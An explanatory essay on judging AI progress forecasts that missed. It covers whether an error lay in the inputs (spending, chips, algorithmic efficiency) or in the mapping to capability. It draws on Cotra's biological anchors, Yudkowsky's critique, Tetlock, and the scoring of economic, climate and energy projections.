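# Wrong Inputs or Wrong Models: How to Judge AI Progress Forecasts That Missed

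## How a forecast from inputs to capability is built

An AI progress forecast predicts when AI systems will reach a stated capability, or what they will be able to do by a stated year. Some forecasters just give a date or a probability. Others build a model. They estimate how fast the resources behind AI will grow and how much of those resources the capability needs, then calculate when there will be enough. The resources (money, chips, better algorithms, data) are the forecast's inputs. The rule that turns a quantity of inputs into a capability is the forecast's mapping.

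The roboticist Hans Moravec was forecasting AI capability from inputs in the mid-1970s, and several of the dates that he and later forecasters gave have already failed or look likely to. The error may be in the inputs, in the mapping from inputs to capability, or in both. People disagree about whether the source of the error should affect how much they trust the forecaster next time.

### From money to effective compute

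Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust the system's internal numbers until its output improves. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, says one reason to base a forecast on the number of operations is that it is fairly easy to count, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

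The first step is to convert dollars into computation. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) work out a rough exchange rate in *GATE*, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI training, costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, which comes to about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. At this rate, a lab that buys $100 million worth of chips and runs them for a year gets 10²⁶ FLOP, which is its physical compute. If it runs them for six months it gets half as much, so the length of training is an input too. The exchange rate holds only for small purchases, because thousands of connected chips also need cooling, power and fast networking, and very large orders run into the limits of the semiconductor supply chain.

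Physical compute is only part of the story, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Erdil and colleagues explain the idea with programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard type, Boolean satisfiability problems. If today's programs are 300 times better than those of the 1990s, then one operation today is worth 300 operations of the 1990s, for that problem. In AI, on their reading of the studies, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves roughly every year. Multiply physical compute by this gain and the result is effective compute:

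effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Doubling any one of the three factors doubles their product. But a better algorithm gets more out of every chip a lab already owns, while a better chip helps only when the lab buys new ones.

In an early calculation, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, multiplied growth in compute by growth in efficiency. They used an existing estimate that the physical compute of the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and their own measurement of a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over the same years. The product, 7.5 million, was their estimate of how much more computation it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than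 that". They called this the most speculative part of their paper.

Effective compute is a relative metric, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, points out. A developer can claim four times the effective compute of GPT-4 at a given test score, but not an amount of effective compute without a comparison. A forecaster therefore has to specify which algorithms set the scale, usually those of the year in which the forecast starts. The simple chain also leaves out data. Erdil and colleagues list the omission of data availability and quality among their model's limitations.

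### From effective compute to a date

The mapping from inputs to capability can be a single threshold, the amount of effective compute that the forecaster thinks a capability needs. Ajeya Cotra's well-known biological anchors model takes its thresholds from estimates of computation in brains and in evolution. As Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the forecast date is when the amount labs can spend reaches the cost of the training needed.

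Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated how much computing human vision requires. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. He assumed that the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple image operation, and that the eye handles ten images a second. On these assumptions, matching human vision would take ten thousand simple operations a second, each on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of at least 1.6 million. Moravec argued that electronics could close a gap of about a million in ten years.

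A threshold is a crude mapping because it doesn't describe progress before the threshold is reached. Erdil and colleagues instead use a graded mapping, in which AI takes over a larger share of the economy's tasks as effective compute increases. The calculation of dates is easiest to follow with a single threshold.

### A toy forecast

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a training run in 2030 and gets 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Its physical compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. Its effective compute, measured relative to 2030 algorithms, is also 10²⁶ FLOP.

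A forecaster expects spending to double every year, FLOP per dollar to grow by a factor of 1.25, and algorithmic efficiency to grow by 1.25 too. Effective compute then grows about 3.1-fold a year (2 × 1.25 × 1.25), which is half an order of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The forecaster puts the threshold at 10³² effective FLOP, six orders of magnitude above the start. At half an order a year the wait is twelve years, and the date is 2042. In general:

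years to wait = log(threshold ÷ starting effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold a year instead of 1.25-fold and nothing else changes, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the forecast date is 2036.

Restoring the original growth factor and lowering only the threshold, from 10³² to 10²⁹, leaves three orders of magnitude to cover. At half an order of magnitude a year, that takes six years, so the forecast date is again 2036.

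A forecaster who published 2042 for a capability that arrived in 2036 would be six years out in either case, and the date alone would not show why. If algorithms improved quickly, the largest training run of 2036 uses 10³² effective FLOP, and the forecaster was right about how much compute the capability takes but underestimated the speed of the field. If the threshold was low, the largest run uses about 10²⁹, and the forecaster was right about the speed of the field but overestimated the compute required by a factor of a thousand. Most of the argument about missed forecasts is over whether the forecaster deserves the same mark in both cases.

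A threshold that is ten times too high makes the forecast date two years too late at the slow growth rate and one year too late at the fast rate, however far off the date is. An error in the growth rate, by contrast, shifts the date more the longer the forecast runs. If the threshold had been twelve orders of magnitude away, the same mistake about algorithms would have shifted the date by twelve years instead of six. The gap between the toy example's growth rates is plausible. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, the biological anchors model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while a later measurement found 10.7-fold.

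### Headline forecasts, conditional forecasts and bare dates

The headline forecast is the single date or probability that people quote, and it includes all the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose the forecaster in the toy example gives even odds to the slow and fast rates of algorithmic progress. The headline forecast is then a 50 percent chance by 2036 and near-certainty by 2042. It combines two conditional forecasts, each of which applies only if its condition holds. One gives 2036 if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the other gives 2042 if it grows threefold.

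In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made a conditional forecast. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a person would need) that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assumed that it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that the amount of compute labs use for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress. Because the horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, these assumptions imply that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. They then applied OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, which slows from about 2028. Under that projection, systems reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend.

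The 2033 forecast is based on the assumptions that compute follows the projection and that AI systems do not begin to speed up AI research without needing more chips (a "software-only singularity"). If OpenAI spent far more than it projected and the one-month horizon came in 2030, the miss would be little evidence against the mapping. Whitfill and colleagues also put the model online, where users can enter their own compute path and keep the rest of the model unchanged.

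The conditions a forecast depends on sometimes fail for non-technical reasons. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at about a trillion operations a second and estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Nobody funded such a programme, so the forecast was never tested. By the end of the decade he was assuming an effort like that of the weapons laboratories, and allowed twenty years. By the mid-1980s that looked unlikely as well, so he began to ask when a computer costing $10,000 would be fast enough.

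Other forecasters give a date without stating any inputs. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published tables of predictions that used a small set of labels, including NIML ("not in my lifetime"), which he defines as not before 2050. A reader who has only the label cannot tell whether Brooks expects a shortage of chips and money or thinks no amount of them would be enough. Such a forecast is easy to mark right or wrong, but if it turns out wrong, there are no stated inputs or model to check for the error.

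### Four ways to miss

A forecast that states its inputs can go wrong in four ways, one of which nobody notices. The table holds the toy forecast of 2042 fixed (growth of 3.1-fold a year, threshold of 10³²) and varies what turns out to be true.

| What was wrong | True yearly growth | True threshold (effective FLOP) | Capability arrives | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input | 10-fold | 10³² | 2036 | 6 years |
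| The mapping | 3.1-fold | 10²⁹ | 2036 | 6 years |
| Both, in the same direction | 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 2033 | 9 years |
| Both, in opposite directions | 10-fold | 10³⁸ | 2042 | none |

When both parts are wrong in the same direction, the miss can't be divided neatly between them. Each error alone shifts the forecast by six years, but together they shift it by only nine, because a lower threshold leaves less distance for fast growth to shorten. Whichever error is counted first accounts for six of the nine years, and the other accounts for three. A statement such as "two-thirds of the miss was down to the inputs" therefore depends on the order in which the errors were counted.

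In the last row, the forecaster got the date right despite being wrong a millionfold about the threshold and badly wrong about growth. Anyone who looked only at dates would miss both errors. Moravec's revisions show how changes can cancel like this without anyone intending it. In the mid-1980s, by his own account, he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the brain's ten trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to a hundred trillion and cut the price of the machine to $1,000, which together required a hundred times as much computation per dollar. But computing costs had begun to fall faster, so the date again came out at about 2030. His forecast can't be called an error yet, because 2030 has not arrived, but a reader who followed only the date would have thought that hardly anything had changed.

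### Three views on credit

Suppose a forecaster predicts a capability for 2042, it arrives in 2036, and the forecaster says the model was sound and only the algorithms came as a surprise. On one view, this excuse earns no credit, because choosing the inputs was part of forecasting the date, and a forecaster who can always blame the inputs can never be shown to be wrong. By this standard, Brooks and a modeller with a hundred parameters are both judged by how close their forecasts were.

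Others prefer to score the parts of a forecast separately, because a forecaster who had the threshold right knew something about AI that should help with the next forecast, even though the date was wrong. To check the threshold, they rerun the old model with the measured growth rate and leave everything else unchanged. In the toy example, the rerun gives exactly 2036, so the forecaster's excuse holds. The same test reveals the error of the lucky forecaster in the last row of the table, whose model gives 2036 with the true growth rate, six years before the capability arrives.

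A third camp doubts that errors in the inputs can be cleanly separated from errors in the mapping from inputs to capability. Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly. They infer it from how well systems perform, so any measurement of it already includes a judgement about capability and depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled about every sixteen months in image recognition and about every six months in machine translation. Re-running the toy model with the translation rate gives 2036, which vindicates the forecaster, while the image-recognition rate gives about 2040, which leaves most of the error in the mapping.

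## The case for judging a forecast only by its headline

People who judge a forecast only by its headline have a practical reason: whoever relies on a forecast relies on its date.

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed it in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and gave its headline forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. He estimated that the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, and thought the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2052 has time to train students and wait for them to become professors, but one who expects it in 2030 doesn't. If the date is wrong, the grants go to the wrong things, even if the mistake was in a single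 input.

Cotra surrounded her date with caveats, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued about AI timelines since the 1990s, thinks caveats can make matters worse. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an invented conversation between himself and several forecasters, including a fictional "OpenPhil". When OpenPhil asks for some credit for showing the many ways its estimate could be wrong, he replies that page after page of alternative calculations will probably lead readers to give the whole analysis more authority. He advises adopting a policy that works with two years' warning or less.

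### The inputs belong to the forecast

A growth rate in a model is itself a prediction, and choosing which rates to study carefully is a judgement about what will matter. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components of her model, and her estimate for it turned out to be the furthest off. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, praised her for being open about this but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. A strict judge would add that a large part of a forecaster's skill is knowing which input will most affect the answer.

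The excuse "the model was fine, the input surprised me" is also weak because a headline probability should already account for the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for things like the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges. Ranges would have put more probability on early dates. So a forecaster who was badly surprised by an input had been too sure of it, which made the headline wrong.

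Yudkowsky's version is more sweeping. He says the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the year of the disaster, because nobody knows the current minimum.

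Yudkowsky also rejects the thresholds. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, so the amount a brain uses is no better a guide. Weighting several such thresholds doesn't help, in his view, because they all rest on the same mistake.

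Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that the computation needed for a given capability halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky applied that assumption to the past. It implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with methods from before 2017 and about twice the computation. It also implied that they could have built a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006, given 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, which DeepMind built a decade later. He found this unbelievable. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks of many layers, and extra computation helped them little. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody had a standard way to put the same effort into one large model.

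This 2021 criticism was of the input that went wrong, so the miss was less surprising than the excuse suggests. Yudkowsky did not offer a better rate, though. He argued that no rate could capture changes of method. He has OpenPhil reply that its model fits the past very well, then leaves its argument blank because he could not guess it.

### What experts say after a miss

Anyone can make an excuse after a failed forecast, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has evidence that experts do so readily. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost twenty years. On a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, for instance that a government's position would weaken, hold or strengthen.

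Tetlock then went back to the experts whose forecasts had failed and catalogued their explanations. Some argued that the conditions of the forecast had never been met, because they had predicted what would follow from a policy that was never carried out. Others blamed an outside shock that no theory of politics could be expected to cover. Some said that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it was still coming and they had only got the timing wrong. Others put the result down to bad luck, and some said they had made the right mistake, since the opposite error would have been more dangerous.

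To see how much these defences kept the experts from learning, Tetlock calculated how far they should have changed their minds. He used Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of her theory. She gives an event a 20 percent chance if her theory is right and a 60 percent chance if her rivals are right. If the event happens, her own estimates imply that her confidence should fall 23 points, to 57 percent.

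Tetlock's experts moved less than that, and how much less depended on their style of thinking. Foxes, his name for experts who draw on many ideas and hedge, moved about 59 percent of the prescribed distance when events surprised them. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, moved about 19 percent. In the example, a fox would drop to about 66 percent and a hedgehog only to about 76. Tetlock's earlier chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, follows experts as events confirm or contradict their conditional forecasts. Those who were wrong used the defences and so kept most of their confidence in the views that had misled them.

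Several of the defences have counterparts in AI forecasting. "Algorithms improved faster than anyone could have known" is the outside-shock defence, and "the model assumed that spending would grow faster" is the defence that a condition was not met. A strict judge would reject them all, since an excuse that is available after every miss cannot distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. But Tetlock's evidence is about how people use excuses. It doesn't show that the excuses are false, and sometimes the condition really did fail. His experts were also mostly defending opinions, whereas a forecaster who publishes a model with its inputs gives critics a way to check the excuse.

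### Thirty years from now

Yudkowsky suspects that something other than the inputs produced Cotra's date. He cites a rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast. Cotra's report came out in 2020 with a median of about 2050. When the fictional OpenPhil in his essay explains that the model has a parameter for algorithmic progress, he says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let it produce thirty years so exactly.

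The charge doesn't require dishonesty. A modeller chooses dozens of numbers, each from a reasonable range, and looks for mistakes only until the answer seems respectable. If that happened here, assuming faster algorithmic progress would not have produced an earlier date, because the modeller would have found a reason to raise the thresholds or assume slower growth in spending. Asking which input was wrong would then be pointless, because the inputs would not really have determined the date.

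Cotra could influence her forecast through her choice of inputs. Her main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month figure for image recognition. She lengthened this to two or three years, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet work directly on transformative AI. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

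The small size of the adjustment weakens the charge, though. A halving time of sixteen months means efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, while the later estimate Alexander uses is threefold. Without the adjustment, Cotra would have closed at most a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the error came from the shortage of measurements in 2020, when she knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure efficiency, which mostly covered older problems outside machine learning. She also put the adjustment in writing, where critics could find it.

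None of this clears her completely, because she could have steered the result with the other parameters. Her move to an earlier median of 2040 by 2022 doesn't settle the question either, since she could have made it because she had learned something or because she was following the opinion of the people around her. Only a modeller who fixed every input before seeing a date could rule out steering, and a suspicion that fits almost any result is weak grounds for throwing out a model.

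### The trouble with scoring one date

No date in Cotra's headline has passed, since it is 2026 and the earliest is 2031. When Alexander writes that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, he is comparing it with current forecasts, which he says run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. These may be better, but they are forecasts too, so anyone who wants to score only the headline has to wait for the event.

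Even then there will be only one event to score. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030. Cotra gave about a 10 percent chance of its coming by 2031. The outcome would favor someone who had given 50 percent by five to one, which is real but not overwhelming evidence. A person who had thought the two forecasters equally good would now be about 83 percent sure that the second was better. Spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, can be checked every year. Yudkowsky is hard to score because he has offered few numbers. The closest thing Alexander found in 2022 was a not altogether serious even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

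Scoring the date alone also rewards luck. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, someone who in 2000 simply repeated the thirty years of Platt's law will have a perfect score. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, he tells Moravec, who is predicting strong AI for about 2010, that it could arrive then and the reasoning would still be broken. Although Yudkowsky is the best-known critic of Cotra's report, he doesn't really judge forecasts by their headlines. He objected to the report's method, and would have done so even if its date had been right.

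Yudkowsky makes another concession that someone judging only by the headline could not. One of his characters notices that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain but not the computation needed to produce one, and offers a corrected forecast. Yudkowsky rejects that forecast too, but grants that an argument sometimes has one flaw and works once it is fixed. Finding out whether this is true of Cotra's model requires examining it, because knowing that her date was too late doesn't show which number to change. A later analyst examined a successor of her model and got about 2030 after putting in measured inputs.

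### Right for the wrong reason?

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and on present evidence he looks closer to the truth. But his main argument was that researchers would find a different and cheaper way to build it. He pointed to earlier shifts, from hand-written search programs to statistical methods and then to very large neural networks, and was sure more would follow. He also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability one might expect of a GPT-4.

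In early 2026, Alexander thought that no such change of paradigm had occurred. Progress had come from bigger data centres and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for the structure of his argument, that either deep learning would pay off early or someone would replace it before the 2050s, and both routes lead to an earlier date. Yudkowsky had allowed that AI might arrive by 2025 through known methods, in which case Cotra's model would have failed somewhere else. Someone who scores only the conclusion gives him full marks whichever route AI took, even if he thought the other more likely.

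In Yudkowsky's defense, he predicted that AI would come to use computing power in a way that Cotra's model did not describe, and reasoning models look like an example. These models, which developers began releasing in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, so much of the computation goes into producing the answer instead of training the system. Alexander accepts that 2024 brought a visible jump in the length of task that AI could handle, but thinks it too small to count as the kind of breakthrough he took Yudkowsky to mean. He adds that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring, though Yudkowsky's defenders could fairly reply that this omission was his whole objection to her model.

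Much of this disagreement is about the word "paradigm". At one point Yudkowsky sets a low bar, saying that even a modest change within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Reasoning models may well meet that standard. So would ordinary algorithmic progress at the rate since measured, which Cotra's model already included but set too low. By that standard his prediction came true, but it is hard to distinguish from the claim that she had underestimated an input. If he meant a change as large as the one from the programs of 2006 to today's systems, it had not happened by early 2026.

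## The case for scoring inputs and model separately

The toy forecast of 2042 combines four claims, three about growth rates and one about the threshold, and any of them can be right while the others are wrong. People who want to score the parts separately say that a single score for the date doesn't show which claims were right, and that the next forecaster needs to know.

Like AI forecasters, economists, climate scientists and energy analysts use models that depend on guesses about the future, and they have ways of telling a bad guess from a bad model. Their results also help to show whether separate scoring just excuses modellers for bad forecasts.

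### Supplying the true inputs afterwards

Economists distinguish ex ante from ex post forecasts. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* defines an ex ante forecast as one that uses only information available in advance. If a model predicts consumer spending from income, savings and unemployment, an ex ante forecast for next year needs forecasts of all three. An ex post forecast uses the actual figures once they are known, so nobody could have made it in advance. Comparing the two helps show whether an error came from poor forecasts of the inputs or from a poor model.

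The comparison only works if the analyst uses later data on the inputs but not on the outcome, so the model can't be re-estimated on the period it is supposed to forecast. This rules out moving the threshold in an old AI forecasting model after seeing what current systems can do, because almost any model could be made to give the right date that way.

Exchange rate models did badly on this test. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) examined three leading models that explained the dollar's value by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one case, trade balances. All three fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff estimated them on data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark and the yen up to twelve months ahead. They repeated this, adding a month of data each time,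 until the data ran out in June 1981.

Meese and Rogoff expected defenders of the exchange rate models to blame bad forecasts of the inputs, so they gave the models the inputs' actual values. A random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will be the same as today's, still did as well as any of the models, so the input forecasts could not be to blame. Rogoff later explained that they had tested the models on data outside the period used to estimate them because a good fit to the past can hide a badly specified model or coefficients that change over time.

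Economists at the European Central Bank found nearly the opposite. In the first quarter of 2022, euro area inflation was 2.0 percentage points higher than the bank's staff had projected three months earlier, the largest such error since their projections began in 1998. The staff take their energy price assumptions from futures markets, where almost nobody had expected prices to rise so far. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, used the bank's own models to estimate that wrong assumptions accounted for about three-quarters of the recent errors, and for 1.6 of the 2.0 points in that worst quarter. Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, later attributed about 70 percent of the inflation error to unexpected energy and food prices.

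The three-quarters figure probably overstates how much of the error came from inputs. For gas and electricity, Chahad and colleagues counted any miss in energy inflation that oil prices and exchange rates did not explain as an input error. But in some countries, higher wholesale electricity prices reached consumers almost immediately, instead of after three to twelve months as before. A model that had the right wholesale price but assumed the usual delay would still have missed, because its mapping was wrong.

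The split was rough, but it helped the staff decide what to change. They had used the oil price as a guide to gas prices because the two had always moved together. When gas prices stopped following oil prices, the staff added separate assumptions for gas, wholesale electricity and emissions permits. The headline error alone would have shown only that inflation was higher than they expected.

### Two marks for old climate projections

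A climate projection also has an input and a mapping. The modeller assumes future concentrations of carbon dioxide and other gases, and the model calculates how much the planet warms. Forcing links the two. It is the change that these gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, in two ways. The headline score compared projected and observed temperature over time. The second compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, which tests the model's physics separately from the modeller's assumptions about emissions. To calculate it, they measured how steeply temperature rose with forcing, in the projection and in the observations, and multiplied each slope by 3.7 watts per square metre,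 the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero.

Ten of the 17 projections passed on temperature over time, and 14 passed on warming per unit of forcing. When Hausfather and colleagues accounted for forcing, five projections went from failing to passing, and one went from passing to failing.

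The best-known of the five is from the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues, whose 1988 projections featured prominently in testimony to Congress. They published three scenarios and called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred. But its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the measured forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced about 21 percent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. The assumed gases therefore explain a little over half of the overshoot, and the model may also have been somewhat too sensitive.

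J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection went the other way. It was one of the best on temperature, with a skill score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. On warming per unit of forcing, it scored 0.41. Mitchell counted only carbon dioxide, which made his forcing too low. He also assumed that the air responds to forcing at once, without the oceans first soaking up heat, which probably made his warming per unit of forcing too high. The two errors cancelled, as they do for the lucky forecaster in the toy example.

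The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, so separate scoring did not raise scores overall. Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79 when Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the forcing, but Mitchell's fall and others like it offset the gains. The number of passes did rise, partly because nobody knows past forcing very precisely, which widens the intervals on the second test and makes it easier to pass.

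The second test can also give the wrong result. Hansen's Scenarios A and B passed it, but Scenario C failed. The test assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, and in Scenario C forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. Since all three scenarios used the same model, the fault was in the test. The ratio of outcome to input is a fair measure of a model only when the assumed input was not too far from the real one.

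Hausfather and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that climate modellers can't be expected to predict emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. That defence is weaker for AI. Hansen's team published a range of scenarios and stated the assumptions behind each, whereas someone who gives a single date for transformative AI is also predicting spending and algorithms. Separate scoring records both results, so a good score for the model doesn't cancel a bad score for the date.

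Scoring inputs and model separately supports a claim about climate models that temperature alone could not. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cites the comparison as a reason to believe that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart from the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), also shows both comparisons.

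### A good total from two bad numbers

Errors that cancel are much harder to notice when the total is accurate. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published projections of the country's energy use almost every year since 1982. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) compared two decades of these projections with actual energy use. The average error was about 2 percent for projections up to nine years ahead and about 4 percent at 10 to 13 years, which is much better than the usual record of forecasts of energy prices or economic growth.

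Energy use is GDP multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. O'Neill and Desai checked the two separately and found that in projections of ten years or more, GDP was too high by over 15 percent and energy intensity was too low by over 15 percent. Errors of exactly 15 percent would nearly cancel, leaving total energy use only about 2 percent too low, because 1.15 × 0.85 is 0.98. The GDP forecasts came mostly from an outside consulting firm and the intensity came from the EIA's own model, so checking them separately is close to checking the inputs and the model separately.

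O'Neill and Desai point out that improving only one of the two forecasts would make the total worse. If the EIA had used the correct GDP and kept its intensity forecast 15 percent too low, its forecast of energy use would have been 15 percent too low instead of 2. This is approximate, because the EIA's model calculates intensity partly from GDP, and O'Neill and Desai divided the published figures without running the model again. The lucky forecaster's model also did worse with the true growth rate than with the wrong one.

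O'Neill and Desai also removed errors caused by year-to-year jumps in energy use from weather and oil prices, because the EIA built its model to project the trend. These jumps account for about one percentage point of error, roughly half the total for projections up to seven years ahead. An AI forecaster might reasonably ask for similar treatment if one lab's delayed release made a trend look slow for a few months.

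The source of an error can also change with the length of the forecast. O'Neill and Desai cite Hillard Huntington's 1994 study of oil-price forecasts made in the 1980s, some of which were wrong by a factor of two or three. For the first half of the decade, Huntington blamed the inputs, mainly wrong figures for GDP and for oil supply from countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. For the late 1980s, he blamed the models, in which demand responded too weakly to changes in price. Someone who checked the forecasts in 1985 and found only the inputs wrong would have trusted the models too much.

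O'Neill and Desai found no clear improvement in the EIA's projections of consumption, GDP or intensity since 1982, even though the agency replaced its model in the 1990s. In its evaluation two years later, the EIA (2005) listed average errors of 5.5 to 6 percent for GDP and about the same for energy intensity. Knowing which parts are wrong doesn't by itself fix them, but someone who looked only at total energy use would have seen no reason to try, and would have been relying on the errors to keep cancelling. O'Neill and Desai quote Hans Landsberg's warning, "Nor can you bank on offsetting errors." Landsberg had reviewed an energy projection he helped make in 1963 and found that its accurate totals almost always came from large errors that cancelled.

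### Scores that add up

The climate and energy forecasts gave single figures, but many AI forecasts are probabilities. With the right scoring rule, their error can be divided exactly between the inputs and the model. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and every other score is negative. A forecaster who gave the event 50 percent scores −0.69, and one who gave it 10 percent scores −2.30.

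Let x be what happens to an input and y what happens to the capability. The probability of both is the probability of x multiplied by the probability of y given x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability of y if x happens. The left side is the score for the joint forecast, the forecast of the whole outcome. On the right, log p(x) is the score for the input, and log p(y | x) is the score for the mapping. They add up to the joint score with nothing left over and nothing counted twice.

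Suppose two forecasters are asked in 2026 whether a capability will arrive by 2030. Forecaster A puts the chance of high spending at 10 percent. She gives the capability an 80 percent chance of arriving if spending is high and a 5 percent chance if it is low. Forecaster B puts the chance of high spending at 60 percent, and gives the capability a 20 percent chance if spending is high and a 1.25 percent chance if it is low.

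A's headline forecast is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, and B's is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.0125, so both are 12.5 percent. Spending turns out to be high, and the capability arrives.

| What is scored | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Input: high spending | −2.30 | −0.51 |
| Mapping: the capability, given high spending | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Joint forecast: high spending and the capability | −2.53 | −2.12 |
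| Headline: the capability | −2.08 | −2.08 |

(A's first two scores add up to −2.53 before rounding.) The forecasters tie on the headline forecast, but B is ahead on the joint forecast because he gave what happened a 12 percent probability and A gave it 8 percent. A understood what high spending would do but didn't expect it, while B expected the spending but underestimated its effect.

The joint score differs from the headline score because the headline probability also counts the chance that the capability would arrive with low spending, which did not happen. That outcome made up 4.5 points of A's 12.5 percent but only half a point of B's. If told only that the capability would arrive, A would have inferred a 64 percent chance of high spending (8 ÷ 12.5) and B a 96 percent chance. The logarithms of these, −0.45 and −0.04, are the gaps between each forecaster's headline score and joint score.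 The joint score therefore also measures how well each forecaster predicted the way the capability would arrive.

B's lead on the joint forecast is small. A reader who had thought the two equally good would now be 60 percent sure that B was better. The separate scores are more informative. B gave high spending six times the probability that A did, but given high spending, A gave the capability four times the probability that B did. A reader could combine B's forecast of spending with A's forecast of what spending buys. The probability of the capability would then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50 percent, while neither forecaster had gone above 12.5 percent. The most practical argument for scoring the parts is that the best available forecast may be a combination that nobody published, and only separate scores show how to put it together.

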